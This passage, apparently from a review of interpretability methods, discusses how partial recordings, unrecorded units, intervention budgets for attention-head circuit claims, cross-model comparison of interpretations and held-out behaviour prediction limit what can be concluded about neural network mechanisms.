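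Choosing the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every internal state and to include a justification for whatever it leaves out. They also consider no longer requiring a unique explanation, since one that correctly predicts the effects of interventions is useful even if another does too.

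### When recordings cover only part of a network

Neuroscientists often record a small fraction of the neurons in a circuit, train an artificial network to reproduce the recordings, and then study the artificial network. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) tested this procedure on simulated circuits with known mechanisms.

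Two of the circuits added up an input over time. One stored the total along a line of fixed points. The other passed activity along a chain from one pattern to the next, so it could remember the input only for about as long as activity took to travel the chain. The researchers recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a separate linear model with five internal variables to each set of recordings. Both models reproduced the recordings very well, and both appeared to have a line of fixed points. In each model, the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest, whereas earlier studies had accepted a ratio of 2 as evidence of such a line.

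The model of the chain was wrong because a model with few variables cannot contain a long chain, so it can produce a long memory only through activity that decays slowly. For example, suppose a pulse travels along 100 units, one per step, while another unit adds up their activity. That unit's activity is 1 for 100 steps and then 0. If we record only this unit for the first 50 steps, a model with a single unit that sustains its own activity fits the recording perfectly. We could tell the two apart by recording for longer, or by silencing unit 60 just as the pulse arrives. Silencing unit 60 erases the memory in the chain, but it should make no difference if the recorded unit sustains its own activity.

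When the simulated circuit really had a line of fixed points, the fitted model recovered it. Finding such a line in a fitted model is therefore weak evidence that the circuit has one, because both mechanisms produce that result. In nonlinear circuits, Qian and colleagues also obtained models with stable fixed points and limit cycles that the original lacked. This affects attempts to use the same analysis on brains, but doesn't undermine the studies of trained recurrent networks described earlier, where researchers had access to all the units.

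The *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* also cautions that a model can reproduce neural activity well without having the right dynamics. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tested models trained on current and voltage data from the classic equations for a nerve impulse, and found that less variation among the fitted descriptions does not establish that they have recovered the dynamics.

Knowing the wiring can help remove the ambiguity. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), which used a simulated zebrafish, an unconstrained model largely missed the influence of one group of cells on another and relied on spurious feedback within the second group. A second model recovered the pattern of influence after it was given a map of the possible connections between the groups, but not their strengths. When the researchers pushed both models into an extreme state, the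 unconstrained one produced oscillations that the true circuit did not.

### The unit nobody recorded

He and colleagues show that failing to record one unit of their four-unit parity network can leave its integrated information largely undetermined. Suppose an experimenter sets all four units, lets the network update once and records units 1, 2 and 3. The reliability of unit 4 affects only unit 4's own next state, so it doesn't affect the recording. Networks that differ only in this reliability give identical data, but their integrated information can differ by up to 1.13 bits. Any valid 95% interval for integrated information must then be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, and the largest possible value for four units is 1.21 bits.

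That extreme case occurs only when the recorded units are equally reliable. With reliabilities of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83, the minimum width is about 0.3 bits, or 0.47 if unit 4 might exactly match the least reliable of them. Recording the same three units one update later resolves the ambiguity, because by then unit 4's mistakes have affected them.

Recording for longer doesn't remove the ambiguity when two units are unrecorded. A unit's fidelity is defined here as the average of its noise term, 2p − 1. In a five-unit parity network that starts from a known state, recordings of three units depend on the other two units' fidelities only through their product. Fidelities of 0.40 and 0.80 give the same data as 0.50 and 0.64, since both pairs multiply to 0.32.

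An experimenter can separate them by setting unit 4's state after the first update. This removes unit 4's noise, so the activity that reaches the other units depends only on unit 5's fidelity. The table gives the chance that unit 1 is off after two updates when all units are initially off, the experimenter sets unit 4 to off, and the recorded units have the unequal reliabilities given above.

| Fidelities of units 4 and 5 | Without intervention | After setting unit 4 |
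|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.80 | 53.5% | 58.9% |
| 0.50 and 0.64 | 53.5% | 57.1% |

The intervention makes it possible to tell these two networks apart, but an experimenter who reads only unit 1 needs at least about 4,600 trials to do so at the 5% error level, according to the formula for the information distance.

### What a claim about a circuit costs

He and colleagues also audited seven language models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on up to three tasks each. For every model and task, they searched all the attention heads for small sets that might carry the answer, and ran a pilot study to estimate how often each set succeeded in interchange interventions. They then registered claims of the form "some set of at most k heads succeeds more than 90% of the time", and predicted how many interventions each claim would need, before running the interventions that tested the claims.

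The researchers certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and 45,000 interventions per claim. The three exceptions all came from the SmolLM2 family. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within a range that the researchers had expected to contain it 80% of the time. The 5% error limit applied to each claim separately, so the chance of at least one wrong certification could exceed 5%, but every certified set also exceeded its threshold on fresh prompts.

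The high success rate partly reflects how the researchers chose the claims. They registered a claim only if the pilot had found a set that exceeded the threshold, so 220 out of 223 is not an estimate of how often published claims about circuits are true. A comparison with the ordinary practice of judging a claim from a batch of prompts is more informative. On claims that were false by half a percentage point, this practice led to the wrong conclusion 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. The certificates led to no wrong conclusions in 3,600 audits.

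Showing that some set of three heads suffices takes far fewer interventions than showing that no smaller set does, because the experimenter needs to find only one set that works. If a set's true success rate were 90%, the chance of 29 successes in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, so a set that always succeeds can meet a 5% error limit in 29 interventions. Trying many candidate sets raises this number, because one of them may succeed by luck, but the increase grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets.

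To establish that no pair suffices, the experimenter has to exclude every pair. Two interventions are enough to exclude a pair that always fails. If a pair succeeded at least 90% of the time, two failures in a row would have a probability of at most 1%, whereas a single failure could have a probability of 10%. The experimenter doesn't need to correct for the number of pairs, because the conclusion can be wrong only if they exclude a pair that suffices. The experiment still requires many interventions because there are so many pairs, as this table for a model with 336 heads shows.

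| Claim at a threshold of 90% | Sets to test | Fewest interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Some set of three heads suffices | 1 | 29 |
| No single head suffices | 336 | 672 |
| No pair suffices | 56,280 | 112,560 |
| No set of three suffices | 6,265,840 | 12,531,680 |

The audits of models this size used 672 to 800 interventions for single heads and 112,560 to 114,148 for pairs, close to these minimums. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two kinds of claim together determined the exact number of heads at this threshold.

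A claim that some set of heads suffices can be true even if many other sets would also suffice, so it doesn't depend on the set being unique. But the claim falls short of an explanation because it doesn't show which algorithm those heads take part in.

### Comparing interpretations without finding them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) offer a way to find out whether two models share an algorithm without knowing what it is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

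To estimate this, a program alters components of each model that lie outside its circuit for the task. These changes should leave the interpretation the same, so they give several variants of each model. The program then takes a variant and asks whether its representations are closer to those of another variant of the same model or to those of a variant of the other model. The distance between representations depends on how well a linear transformation converts one into the other. If f₁ and f₂ are the shares of comparisons in which each model's own variant is at least as close, the score is

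congruity = 1 − |f₁ + f₂ − 1|.

If the models have the same interpretation, both shares should be about one half and the score about 1. If each model's own variants are always closer, both shares are 1 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on models that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 models of each. Pairs of models with the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting model and a counting model averaged 0.01, so the score also reflected how similar the procedures were.

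Earlier work had found different circuits in the GPT-2 and Pythia families for the Mary-and-John task. On this task, the average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier work, but the families also differ in design and training data, so the low score may not come from the algorithm alone. Another experiment compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech. The score was 0.48 for all tokens together and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. The overall score is hard to interpret because it is not known what algorithm, if any, the two tasks share.

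The method doesn't require anyone to interpret the circuit, but someone still has to find it so that the program alters only components that are safe to change. A linear measure of distance may miss representations that match only after a nonlinear change. The score can also mislead, because f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0 also give a score of 1. This could happen if one model's variants were tightly clustered in the middle of the other's widely scattered ones. The result also depends on the chosen level of description, so the method cannot by itself settle whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm or two.

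### Predicting answers to new inputs

A practical way to test internal evidence is to check whether it predicts behaviour that earlier outputs don't. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tried this with 270 small transformers that judged strings of up to 40 brackets. As in the eight-bracket example, the training data left out the critical strings, on which the count rule and the matching rule disagree. Every model was at least 99% accurate on the ordinary strings.

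A string breaks the matching rule if closing brackets outnumber opening ones at any position. Some attention heads distinguished such positions from the others, even on ordinary strings. The researchers predicted that models with such a head would follow the matching rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the critical strings. But only 68% of the models that rejected more than half had such a head.

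They then made predictions for held-out models. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen model that follows the matching rule higher than one that doesn't, where 0.5 is chance. In the last column, the held-out models also had a combination of depth and weight decay that was new to the predictor.

| Predictor | Familiar training settings | Unfamiliar training settings |
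|---|---|---|
| Presence of the heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who had already studied models with the same settings would therefore predict better from the settings than from the heads. The heads became useful when the settings were new. Even then, a tester who had the critical strings could run them on the model, so predicting from the heads is most useful when nobody can test the relevant inputs. The researchers also knew both rules before they looked for heads, and the search would be harder in a model whose rules were unknown.

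A feature can predict a rule without helping to carry it out. The researchers flattened the attention, so that every head drew equally on all earlier tokens. In models with one type of predictive head, this weakened the rule those heads predicted, as one would expect. In models with another type, it strengthened the predicted rule, so those heads had been suppressing it. In a second set of 79 models, which turned English statements into questions, heads that predicted the rule had almost no effect on it.

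Another 18 of the bracket models followed neither rule on the critical strings. They accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. They could not have relied on this shortcut for ordinary strings, because it accepts about half of the incorrect ones. A model may therefore use one mechanism on familiar inputs and another on new ones, however well researchers understand the first.

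### Outputs, recordings and interventions

Which kind of evidence separates two mechanisms depends on where they differ.

| Mechanisms to tell apart | Outputs | Recordings | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count rule and matching rule | Separate them on critical strings | Predict the rule, with some errors | Show which attention patterns support the rule |
| Parity loop and chain, two updates after the input | Identical | One interior unit separates them | Not needed |
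| Parity networks with equal products of unrecorded fidelities | Identical | Identical for the recorded units | Setting an unrecorded unit separates them |

A single output can show that a network does not follow a proposed rule. A recording of the network's internal activity can reveal what information is present, but only an intervention can show whether the network uses that information, and only for the inputs tested.

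When Li, Kaufmann and colleagues flattened the attention in their bracket models, accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but the effects on the critical strings were substantial. The two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). An experimenter who intervened only on ordinary strings could have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.
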